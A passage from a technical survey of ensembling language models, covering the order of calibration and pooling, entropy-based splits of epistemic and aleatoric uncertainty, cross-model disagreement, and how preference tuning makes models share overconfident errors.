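Temperature scaling also needs probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so it has no effect on the 100% confidence of a unanimous vote, which an overconfident model produces when it repeats the same answer every time. One fix is to add a small count to every option before scaling. Another is histogram binning, which replaces each level of confidence with the accuracy measured at that level. If unanimous answers were right 75% of the time on labelled questions, new unanimous answers get a confidence of 0.75. Wu and Gales advise against binning each member before pooling when there are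 more than two options, because the adjusted probabilities may no longer sum to one.

### When the order matters for tuned language models

The comparisons above used classifiers trained on labelled examples, mostly images. The closest test on a preference-tuned model is Hua and colleagues' experiment with text-davinci-003, described in the section on rephrased prompts. They averaged over the prompts and then fitted one temperature, but did not report results for the opposite order.

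Still, it is possible to work out when the order should matter. If the user has calibrated every member, the members' average confidence equals their average accuracy. The amount by which the pool is underconfident is therefore

$$\text{acc}_{\text{pool}}-\text{conf}_{\text{pool}} = (\text{acc}_{\text{pool}}-\text{acc}_{\text{members}}) + (\text{conf}_{\text{members}}-\text{conf}_{\text{pool}}).$$

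The first term on the right is the accuracy that pooling gains, and the second is the confidence it loses where the members disagree. In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiment, pooling raised accuracy by 0.076. If the pool was underconfident at every confidence level, the loss of confidence was about 0.056, the rest of the ECE of 0.132. Both terms should be smaller for prompts given to one tuned model, because the members usually agree and pooling adds little accuracy. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, accuracy even fell by two points.

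In an earlier example, a model answered two-option questions under five prompts, with 95% confidence and 70% accuracy under each. The prompts agreed on 80% of the questions and split three to two on the rest. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time when the prompts agree and 50% when they split. The table shows the results of each procedure, with temperatures fitted by minimizing log loss on a large labelled set.

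| Method | Confidence, prompts agree | Confidence, prompts split | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.273 |
| One prompt with a temperature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.210 |
| Pool only | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.234 |
| Calibrate each prompt, then pool | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.202 |
| Fit both together | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.200 |
| Pool, then calibrate | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.200 |

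For a model this overconfident, whether to recalibrate matters much more than whether to do it before or after pooling. Pooling alone leaves most of the overconfidence, while each of the three recalibrated pools removes most of it. Calibrating the prompts first makes the pool slightly too cautious when the prompts agree. Calibrating first does more harm as the members become better calibrated or more varied, so the order matters more for models from different developers than for paraphrased prompts.

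However, calibrating such models individually can also help. Suppose model X always states 99% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while model Y states 80% and is right 80% of the time. When they disagree on a two-option question, the linear pool gives X's answer a probability of 59.5%. A temperature applied to the pool can't change that choice. If the user calibrates X first, its confidence falls to 60%, and the pool then gives Y's answer 60%. If their errors are independent, Y is right in 73% of such disagreements. The pool now chooses the better answer but is underconfident, which a second calibration after pooling can correct.

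Wu and Gales tried this combination with their four kinds of network. They pooled and calibrated each kind separately, combined the four results with learned weights, and calibrated the final pool. The weights ranged from 0.02 for LeNet, the weakest, to 0.49 for Wide ResNet. Calibrating the final pool lowered the ECE from 0.022 to 0.012 and the log loss from 0.577 to 0.570. For language models, the same procedure would need one temperature for each model, one for the pool, and any weights. These are few enough parameters to fit on a few hundred labelled questions.

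### An ensemble against one temperature-scaled model

If a few hundred labelled questions are available, the simplest alternative to an ensemble is a single model with a temperature, which can have a lower ECE. In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiment, the single model's ECE was 0.021, compared with 0.034 for the pool they calibrated after averaging. But the pool had a much lower log loss (0.770 against 1.07) and Brier score (0.303 against 0.396), largely because its accuracy was 7.6 percentage points higher. Fredsgaard and Schmidt's results on CIFAR-10 also favour the ensemble. With 1% of the data held out, individually scaled networks had an average log loss of 0.154, compared with 0.129 for an ensemble of four networks with a shared temperature.

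Averaging over prompts gives tuned language models a smaller gain over temperature scaling. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, it improved the Brier score by only 0.01 beyond what temperature scaling had achieved. A gain of this size is plausible given the five-prompt example, where temperature scaling alone lowers the Brier score from 0.273 to 0.210 and the ensemble lowers it only to 0.200. Accuracy stays at 70%, so that last improvement comes entirely from assigning less confidence to the questions on which the prompts disagree.

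Comparing the calibrated pool with one calibrated model on the same held-out questions, using log loss or the Brier score, measures what the ensemble adds beyond recalibration. If the single model is uncalibrated, the difference also includes the effect of reducing confidence, which a single temperature could have achieved.

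## Using disagreement to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

A pooled probability can be low because the model lacks the knowledge needed to answer the question, which is epistemic uncertainty, or because the question or the data leaves the answer open, which is aleatoric uncertainty. For example, "Who is the president of this country?" is ambiguous if the country isn't specified. A web search or a better model can supply missing knowledge, but only the person who asked an ambiguous question can settle what it means. Many ensemble methods use disagreement between members to estimate how much of each kind of uncertainty is present.

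### Splitting the entropy of the pool

The usual method starts from entropy, which is zero when a prediction gives one answer all the probability and largest when it gives every answer the same probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Because the linear pool *p̄* is the average of its members, its entropy is

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\ln \bar p(y).$$

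Replacing ln *p̄*(*y*) with ln *p<sub>m</sub>*(*y*) − ln[*p<sub>m</sub>*(*y*)/*p̄*(*y*)] gives

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\ln\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}.$$

The entropy of the pool is therefore the members' average entropy plus a term for their disagreement. This term is never negative, and it is zero only if all the members make the same prediction. It is also the mutual information between the answer and the member, which is the average fall in entropy from learning which member made the prediction. (*Mapping from Meaning* splits the variance of answer vectors in the same way.) *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Depeweg and colleagues with using the entropy split to measure aleatoric uncertainty by average entropy and epistemic uncertainty by disagreement.

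Here are three cases with two members and a yes-or-no question:

| Probabilities of "yes" | Pool | Entropy of the pool | Members' average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The pool gives 0.50 in both of the first two cases, and only the split shows whether the members are undecided or disagree with each other. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* why disagreement should indicate missing knowledge. If every member had learned the true probabilities, they would all agree, and their average entropy would equal the entropy of the true distribution. Members that have not learned the true probabilities tend to predict different ones.

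Disagreement can miss epistemic uncertainty, as the third case shows. If the right answer is "no", both members make the same mistake for lack of knowledge, yet the disagreement is zero and the total entropy is low. The first case is ambiguous because two members at 0.50 may be predicting a coin toss, or neither may have any relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as a general weakness of the uniform distribution, which represents both complete ignorance and exact knowledge that all outcomes are equally likely.

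Overconfidence also moves uncertainty from the aleatoric term to the epistemic term. Suppose two members should give "yes" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, which is a disagreement of 0.02 nats. If both exaggerate their log-odds fivefold, they give 0.88 and 0.12, and the disagreement rises to 0.33 nats. The pooled probability is 0.50 in both cases, so total uncertainty does not change. With tuned models, a small difference between members can therefore appear as high epistemic uncertainty. A mistake that all members share produces no disagreement, so the epistemic term misses it.

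### Clarified questions and changed examples

The calculation that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty applies to any set of predictions, even if they all come from one model. The meaning of the disagreement depends on what differs between the ensemble members.

Hou and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the question. In input clarification ensembling, one language model writes several clarifications of a question, such as "'This country' refers to the US." The answering model answers the question with each clarification in turn, and the user averages the predictions and splits the total entropy as before. If three clarifications name three countries and the model is certain of each country's president, the average entropy is zero and the disagreement is ln 3, or 1.10. This disagreement comes from the question's ambiguity, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. If the question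 is clear but the model splits its answers 70 to 30 under every clarification, the disagreement is zero and the average entropy is 0.61. Hou and colleagues treat this entropy as epistemic, provided that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. This reverses the roles that disagreement and average entropy have in a model ensemble.

They tested the method with GPT-3.5, estimating probabilities from ten sampled answers grouped by meaning. The task was to pick out ambiguous inputs, so the AUROC is the chance that an ambiguous input gets a higher score than a clear one. AmbigQA contains real questions, some of them subtly ambiguous. AmbigInst, which they created for this test, contains instructions with obvious ambiguities.

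| Score | AUROC, AmbigQA | AUROC, AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answers to the original input | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Average entropy over five sets of few-shot examples | 0.54 | – |
| Disagreement between generated clarifications | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Disagreement between the dataset's own clarifications | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last two rows show that the quality of the clarifications limits the method, because a model can't write clarifications that expose an ambiguity it doesn't detect.

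The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is less reliable. Hou and colleagues say that it departs from the traditional definition and that the method relies on the model being well calibrated. If an overconfident model always gives the same wrong name for a country's president, its answers have no entropy once the question specifies the country, so the method misses its ignorance. Hou and colleagues also tested how well total entropy detects wrong answers, using rephrasings in place of clarifications. On 200 Natural Questions items, it had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for sampling from one wording. On school maths problems, the AUROC rose only from 0.88 to 0.90.

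Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, prompt the model with several sets of few-shot examples and average its probabilities for the class labels. They split the entropy of this average into two parts. They call the disagreement between sets aleatoric because they count the examples as data. The other part, the average entropy within a set, is their measure of epistemic uncertainty, which they attribute to the model and its decoding settings.

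Ling and colleagues tested average entropy and disagreement on Llama 2 models of three sizes, with five text classification datasets and two ways of choosing examples, for a total of 30 settings. Average entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones better than disagreement did in 26 of them, with a mean AUROC of 0.68 against 0.61. Disagreement also depended more on the examples. When the examples for an emotion classification task were replaced with examples from an unrelated grammar task, the AUROC of disagreement fell from between 0.58 and 0.60 to about 0.50, while that of average entropy changed by less than 2%.

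*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that Ling and colleagues have the labels the wrong way round. In its view, disagreement between example sets is epistemic because a better choice of examples could remove it, while the entropy that persists under every set is irreducible. Hou and colleagues' baseline in the table above also uses this opposite labelling for the same kind of ensemble. The choice of labels doesn't change the numbers. In every version, the disagreement is the uncertainty that would go away, on average, if one settled whatever the members differ in.

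### Three sources instead of two

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, replace the two categories with three. Each has its own small ensemble, in which one thing varies and the rest stays fixed:

- Input ambiguity is the entropy of the answers to five paraphrases.
- Knowledge gaps are the entropy of the answers from five LoRA adapters with different random seeds.
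- Decoding randomness is the entropy of five answers sampled from the same model and prompt.

They group answers by meaning before computing each entropy. The three scores do not add up to a total, because an ambiguous prompt can also make sampled answers vary more. Depending on the score, the remedy may be a clarifying question, a search for more information, or a change to the sampling settings. The table gives the AUROC of each score for detecting wrong answers.

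| Questions and model | Paraphrases | Adapters | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| School maths (GSM8K), Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| School maths (GSM8K), Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The score meant to detect missing knowledge was no better than chance on trivia, where missing knowledge should be the main problem. The five adapters probably agreed on almost every question, which would make the score nearly constant and its AUROC close to 0.5. They shared a frozen model, and each gave only its most likely answer. The maths results are harder to interpret because Taparia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference, which is a crude test for a calculation.

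Paraphrases worked well on trivia, but "input ambiguity" may be the wrong name for what they measured. If a model answers a clear question differently when someone rewords it, the model is at fault. Hou and colleagues avoid this problem by using clarifications that give the question different meanings, while paraphrases are supposed to keep its meaning the same.

### Comparing a model with other developers' models

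Adapters and prompts share too much to reveal many of a model's confident mistakes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare its answers with those of other developers' models instead. They need only text. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>n</sub>* be answers from the model under test, let *r<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(*i*)</sup> be answer *j* from comparison model *i* out of *m*, and let *s* be the similarity of two answers, as measured by a model that turns sentences into vectors. The scores are

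$$U_{\text{self}} = 1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j}s(r_k,r_j),$$

$$U_{\text{total}} = 1-\frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k,j}s\bigl(r_k,r_j^{(i)}\bigr),$$

$$U_{\text{cross}} = U_{\text{total}}-U_{\text{self}}.$$

Hamidieh and colleagues call the first score aleatoric, the second total and the third epistemic. Suppose the model under test always answers Sydney, and *s* is 1 when two answers name the same city and 0 otherwise. If three of four comparison models always answer Canberra and the fourth always answers Sydney, the aleatoric score is 0 and the total and epistemic scores are both 0.75. If all four also answer Sydney, every score is 0, as in the third case of the first table.

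These scores differ from the entropy split. The cross score can be negative, for example when the tested model answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, while the others always answer Canberra. The total score depends only on comparisons with other models, because the self-consistency term cancels when the two parts are added. The main experiment therefore tests whether a model's agreement with other models is a better sign of a right answer than its agreement with itself.

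The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each answered 100 prompts from each of ten tasks, and a larger Llama model judged the answers. To keep the number of samples equal, Hamidieh and colleagues computed the self score from ten answers by one model and the total score from two answers by each of the five. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on nine of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

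| Task | Self | Cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions within a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| AmbigQA | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
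| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The total score had a higher AUROC on every task, by up to 0.15. The gain on HotpotQA is the most convincing, because the models got 29 to 42 of the 100 questions wrong. On CoQA and translation, each model made only three to nine errors, too few for a reliable AUROC. With all tasks and models combined, the total score raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75.

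The cross score alone was close to chance on five of the nine tasks, so it cannot replace a model's own consistency. It helped most where self-consistency fails to flag errors. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self scores, where the model was most consistent, the wrong answers had significantly higher cross scores than the right ones. Some earlier methods use a second model only when the first is inconsistent, so they would skip these answers.

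The method also worked on stronger closed models. On SimpleQA, the total score raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On TriviaQA, the total score beat the self score even when the comparison models were smaller than the model being tested. The effect on accuracy was modest. When the models answered only the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the lowest scores, they were right 69.2% of the time with the total score and 66.2% with the self score.

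Disagreement is a poor guide when many different answers are correct. Two good summaries of an article can have little in common, so models can disagree even when all their summaries are acceptable. On XSum, a summarisation task, the cross score had an AUROC of 0.37 for Llama and 0.31 for Qwen, so it was usually higher for acceptable summaries than for bad ones. Across tasks, the score worked better where the models got the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72) and worse where they succeeded on different ones (−0.72).

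These results concern only ranking, but the gains show that tuned models from different developers do not all make the same confident mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that the method can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when the comparison models have similar training data or architectures.

### Disagreement in larger models

If disagreement vanished as models improved, ensembling would stop helping. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how fast it shrinks in base models, using the split of avoidable loss described earlier into a visible part that pooling removes and an invisible part that remains. For a calibrated model, the avoidable loss is epistemic because it equals the information about the next token that the context contains but the prediction leaves out. A model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated, but it leaves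 out all of this information.

They compared pairs of models of the same size from several open families, along with byte-level models of their own. In each family, both parts fell approximately as a power law in the number of parameters. The table covers five series, and its last two columns convert the exponents into the effect of making a model ten times larger.

| Models | Exponent, visible | Exponent, invisible | Fall in visible part | Fall in invisible part |
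|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 42% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |

Disagreement shrinks, but the loss that pooling cannot remove shrinks faster, so larger ensembles of this kind reveal a growing share of what their members have not learned. The claim about the growing share is less certain than the disagreement measurements because it depends on an estimate of how much loss no model could avoid. More training data had little effect on disagreement beyond an early stage, and disagreement lasted longer on hard-to-predict tokens as models grew.

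The result may not carry over to preference-tuned models. The base models were already well calibrated, and recalibration reduced their log loss by less than 1% of the avoidable loss for the byte-level models and less than 0.34% of the total loss for the open models. In a miscalibrated model, avoidable loss also includes calibration error. If preference tuning makes all the members overconfident in the same way, disagreement won't reveal that error, and the visible share of avoidable loss will fall.

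Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives one reason why large models might disagree less than they should. If four members give "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05, and are split into two groups with one member of each kind, both groups average 0.50. The disagreement between the groups is then zero, although the disagreement within each is still 0.49. In general, the disagreement among all members is the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them. As groups grow, their averages converge and the disagreement between them vanishes.

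Kirsch tested this on 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. Larger groups disagreed less, and their disagreement became a poorer signal for detecting images of house numbers, which were unlike the training data. Kirsch suggests that a single wide network acts like such a group because it averages over many internal parts. Wider networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less, at about the same accuracy. Kirsch extracted ten partial networks from one wide network and recovered much of the disagreement found in a separately trained ensemble. These findings fit the hypothesis but do not prove it, and the experiments did not include language models.

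Disagreement can remain useful even when it shrinks. In the digit experiment, it shrank as the networks got wider, yet became slightly better for detecting unfamiliar images. But a user who treats the size of the disagreement as a measure of missing knowledge can underestimate how much is missing.

### Objections to the two-way split

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also objects that mutual information measures how much the ensemble members disagree rather than how much they don't know. Taparia and colleagues cite Kirchhof and colleagues' argument that the standard definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other in open-ended conversation with language models. A question that is ambiguous now may become clear after one more message, so its uncertainty is reducible even though it comes from the input.

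*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty are incompatible. One is the mutual information in the entropy split, and the other is whatever more training data would remove. Suppose every training example comes from region A, where the labels are coin tosses. In region B, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label of a question from region B has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it mutual information between the label and the hidden bit, so by the first definition the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. More data from region A would not reduce it, so by the second definition none of it is epistemic, although one example from region B would remove it.

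Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only a different source can reduce. For example, more web text may never answer a question about a private address, but the right address book will. An ensemble's disagreement does not show whether more of the same data would help or a different source is needed.

Young also shows that disagreement can miss such uncertainty completely. In a version of the example where labels in region B match the hidden bit 90% of the time, the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many such problems, and their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 by the end. Better training made the estimate worse because every network converged to 0.50, the single prediction that minimizes log loss here. When many different solutions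 instead fit the training data perfectly, Young shows for linear models that disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights, which the developer chooses.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account. They retrain networks on reweighted versions of the data and split the resulting disagreement into a part due to the data and a part due to the random seeds. Ensembles that differ only in their seeds capture only the seed part, which was usually the larger one in the paper's classification experiments. Jain and Bates prove that their full estimate approaches the true mutual information as the data grow. The proof assumes that some setting of the network's weights gives exactly the true probabilities and that the data can identify it. Young's example violates the second condition. For base language models, Ravanbakhsh and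 colleagues' invisible loss suggests the first fails too.

Reinforcement learning can quickly remove disagreement. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) trained five adapters on Qwen3-8B to search for solutions to mathematical problems, using the same attempts and the same rewards from an automatic checker for all five. Within two or three passes the adapters' disagreement fell below 0.001, even though they still had more to learn. Adding a penalty that pushes the adapters to respond to different directions in their input prevented this collapse and kept disagreement 1,000 to 10,000 times higher. Riaz and colleagues used the disagreement to steer the search towards less familiar solutions, and the best solution improved on three of four problems. Disagreement only has to point to useful places to explore for this purpose. If it were used to estimate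 how likely an answer is to be wrong, the estimate would depend on the strength of the penalty as well as on what the adapters had learned.

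## Whether members tuned the same way share their overconfidence

Disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal a mistake they all make, and preference tuning may make them all overconfident in the same way. How much overconfidence they share depends on what they have in common, which differs between ensembles of prompts, adapters and whole models.

### What the members have in common

When an ensemble varies only the prompt given to one tuned model, its members share the effect of tuning on confidence, except for the part that depends on the prompt's wording. Adapters trained on one tuned model share nearly as much of this effect, because ensembling can cancel only the differences caused by their random initializations and data orders.

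Different developers train their models on much of the same public text and tune them with similar methods, and their raters may reward the same confident tone. One would expect these models to be overconfident in the same direction and to repeat the same popular misconceptions, but to give different answers to questions where each is guessing.

An ensemble can still improve uncertainty estimates when its members are equally overconfident. Suppose two models both answer a four-option question wrongly, and each splits its remaining probability evenly among the other three options.

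| Answers of models A and B | A's confidence | B's confidence | Linear pool's confidence in A's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option, both sure | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same wrong option, only A sure | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Different wrong options, both sure | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The models in the last row are as overconfident as those in the first, but pooling halves their confidence. Pooling fails to help only when the members all confidently give the same wrong answer. Most studies measure how often models give the same wrong answer, but few measure how confident the models are in it.

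### Why tuned models lean the same way

In the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, tuning worsened the calibration of all six pairs of models, though by very different amounts.

Models also share a pattern in their stated confidence, which changes too little with difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated an average confidence of 88% in their favoured options, and they became more overconfident on harder questions because their confidence did not fall enough. On one task with a wide margin for error, they were underconfident. Their stated confidence was 80.5%, but they were right 92.0% of the time. Pooling models that share this pattern gives a forecast whose confidence also changes too little with difficulty.

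The level of confidence still varies by model. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the average stated confidence of six frontier models ranged from 62% to 88%. Their confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Only Claude Fable 5 had a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it was small (0.12). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Averaging such numbers gives a moderate confidence level but little information about whether an individual answer is right.

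A likely common cause is that much of post-training gives a model no reason to state honest probabilities. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested this by training small models to answer questions and state a confidence *c*. Each reward scheme consists of a reward *f*(*c*) for a right answer and a reward *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected reward is

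$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c).$$

The correctness-only scheme sets *f* to 1 and *g* to 0. The expected reward is then *p* whatever confidence the model states, so the scheme neither punishes nor encourages overconfidence. A scheme based on the Brier score sets *f*(*c*) = 1 − (1 − *c*)² and *g*(*c*) = −*c*², which gives

$$E(c,p) = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The model gets the most reward by stating a confidence *c* equal to its probability *p* of being correct, and loses the square of any difference between them. Its best possible reward, *p*², also rises with *p*, so it gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose to be well calibrated. Tan and colleagues ordered eight such reward schemes from most tolerant of overconfidence to most tolerant of underconfidence.

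Training with correctness-only rewards produced the most overconfident models, while training with the Brier scheme produced well-calibrated ones. On the hard questions of one mathematics dataset, accuracy was only slightly lower with the Brier scheme (31.2%) than with correctness-only rewards (32.3%). Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 models showed a similar pattern, except that Qwen 3 often produced answers in an invalid format when trained on the DeepMath dataset, which disrupted both its accuracy and its calibration.

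The correctness-only reward does not depend on the stated confidence *c*, so training could have moved confidence in either direction. Confidence drifted the same way in different model families, and an ensemble of models trained like this would share the drift. However, Tan and colleagues studied stated confidence in models with a few billion parameters, and they rewarded correctness rather than human preferences.

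Other evidence suggests that the cause is broader than RLHF. The three model families in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* were tuned differently: Llama with RLHF, Mistral with supervised training alone, and Qwen with several stages including DPO. All three became worse at drawing varied samples. Further training without instructions did not have this effect on Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued from the base model on trillions of tokens. Its average distance from the target distributions was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned one.

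### How closely the errors match

The effective-number formula derived earlier converts a correlation between members' errors into a number of independent members.

| Members | Task | Correlation of errors | Members pooled | Effective number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from one open model | Fermi estimates | 0.906 | 30 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Different open models | Fermi estimates | 0.591 | 30 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
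| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasts of events | 0.77 | 3 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Nine judges from seven families | Judging texts | 0.391 | 9 | 2.18 | 2.56 |

The Fermi figures come from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026). Fermi problems ask for rough estimates of quantities, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drink. Fifteen instruction-tuned open models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 problems, and Fortuna and Bertalanič measured each error in powers of ten. They split the error into a part that all of a model's answers to a problem share and a part that varies from sample to sample. The shared part accounted for about 91% of the variance, so combining thirty samples reduced the error of a single sample by a median of only 1.7%.

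The models also leaned the same way. All fifteen overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and all fifteen had a positive average error, although for five of them it was not clearly different from zero. If the fifteen average errors had been independent, pooling would have shrunk them 3.9-fold. Pooling did not shrink them at all. A simple correction fitted to labelled problems did remove the average error, but it left the errors specific to each problem in place. Overconfidence should behave in the same way, because a temperature can correct a lean that all members share but can't tell which individual answers are wrong. (Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the estimates, not the models' confidence in them.)

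*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested three models on 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three gave "yes" too high a probability, by 0.12 on average for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Claude and 0.14 for Gemini, so their average forecast would be too high by 0.11. The reported errors and correlations imply that this average would have a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best model, and 0.084 for the community of human forecasters on the same questions. Averaging the models would therefore help, but much less than averaging three independent forecasters would.

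Part of the 0.77 error correlation comes from the events rather than the models. Two forecasters who give every event a 50% probability make identical errors, which gives a correlation of 1, although neither is overconfident. The paper names overlapping training data, RLHF and similar architectures as possible causes of the correlation but does not separate their effects.

All nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes came from overusing the label "contradiction", which is correct for only 16.5% of the items.

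In multiple-choice tests, one can also count how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard of four-option questions, and 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard where most questions have ten options. On Helm, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On HuggingFace they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% at random. Even unrelated models would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

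More accurate models make the same mistakes more often. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, when two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. The rate is 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds only two percentage points. The effect of accuracy may partly reflect tuning, since tuned models usually score higher than their base models, but accurate models may also resemble each other because they learned from more of the same text.

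Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared base and tuned models directly. Their similarity measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities of all the options. For each question they multiply the two models' probabilities for the same option and add up the products, which gives the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the average of this number over all questions, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the value for independent models that give the right answers the same average probability, then

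$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Zero means the models agree no more than independent models would, and one means they agree completely. The table compares models with similar accuracy and seven or eight billion parameters. Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 come from the same developer but have different architectures.

| Pair | Base versions | Tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
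| Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

After tuning, similarity rose in every pair of models, and at least fourfold in pairs from different developers. The tuned Falcon3 resembled Llama and Mistral more than it resembled its own developer's Mamba model. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their models on similar instruction data. Across 130 models, similarity also rose with accuracy, and more steeply among tuned models than among base models.

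This is the most direct evidence that tuning makes models alike, but tuning may have raised CAPA either by leading the models to the same wrong answers more often or only by making them surer of wrong answers they already shared. Suppose two models favour the same wrong option on every question of a four-option test. If each gives that option a probability of 0.40 and each other option 0.20, CAPA is 0.04. If tuning raises the 0.40 to 0.94 and lowers each 0.20 to 0.02, CAPA rises to 0.83, although neither model has changed an answer. Temperature scaling could undo this added confidence, but not an increase in shared wrong answers.

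### Majority votes that lose to one model

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also beat the vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% the vote missed a right answer that some model had given.

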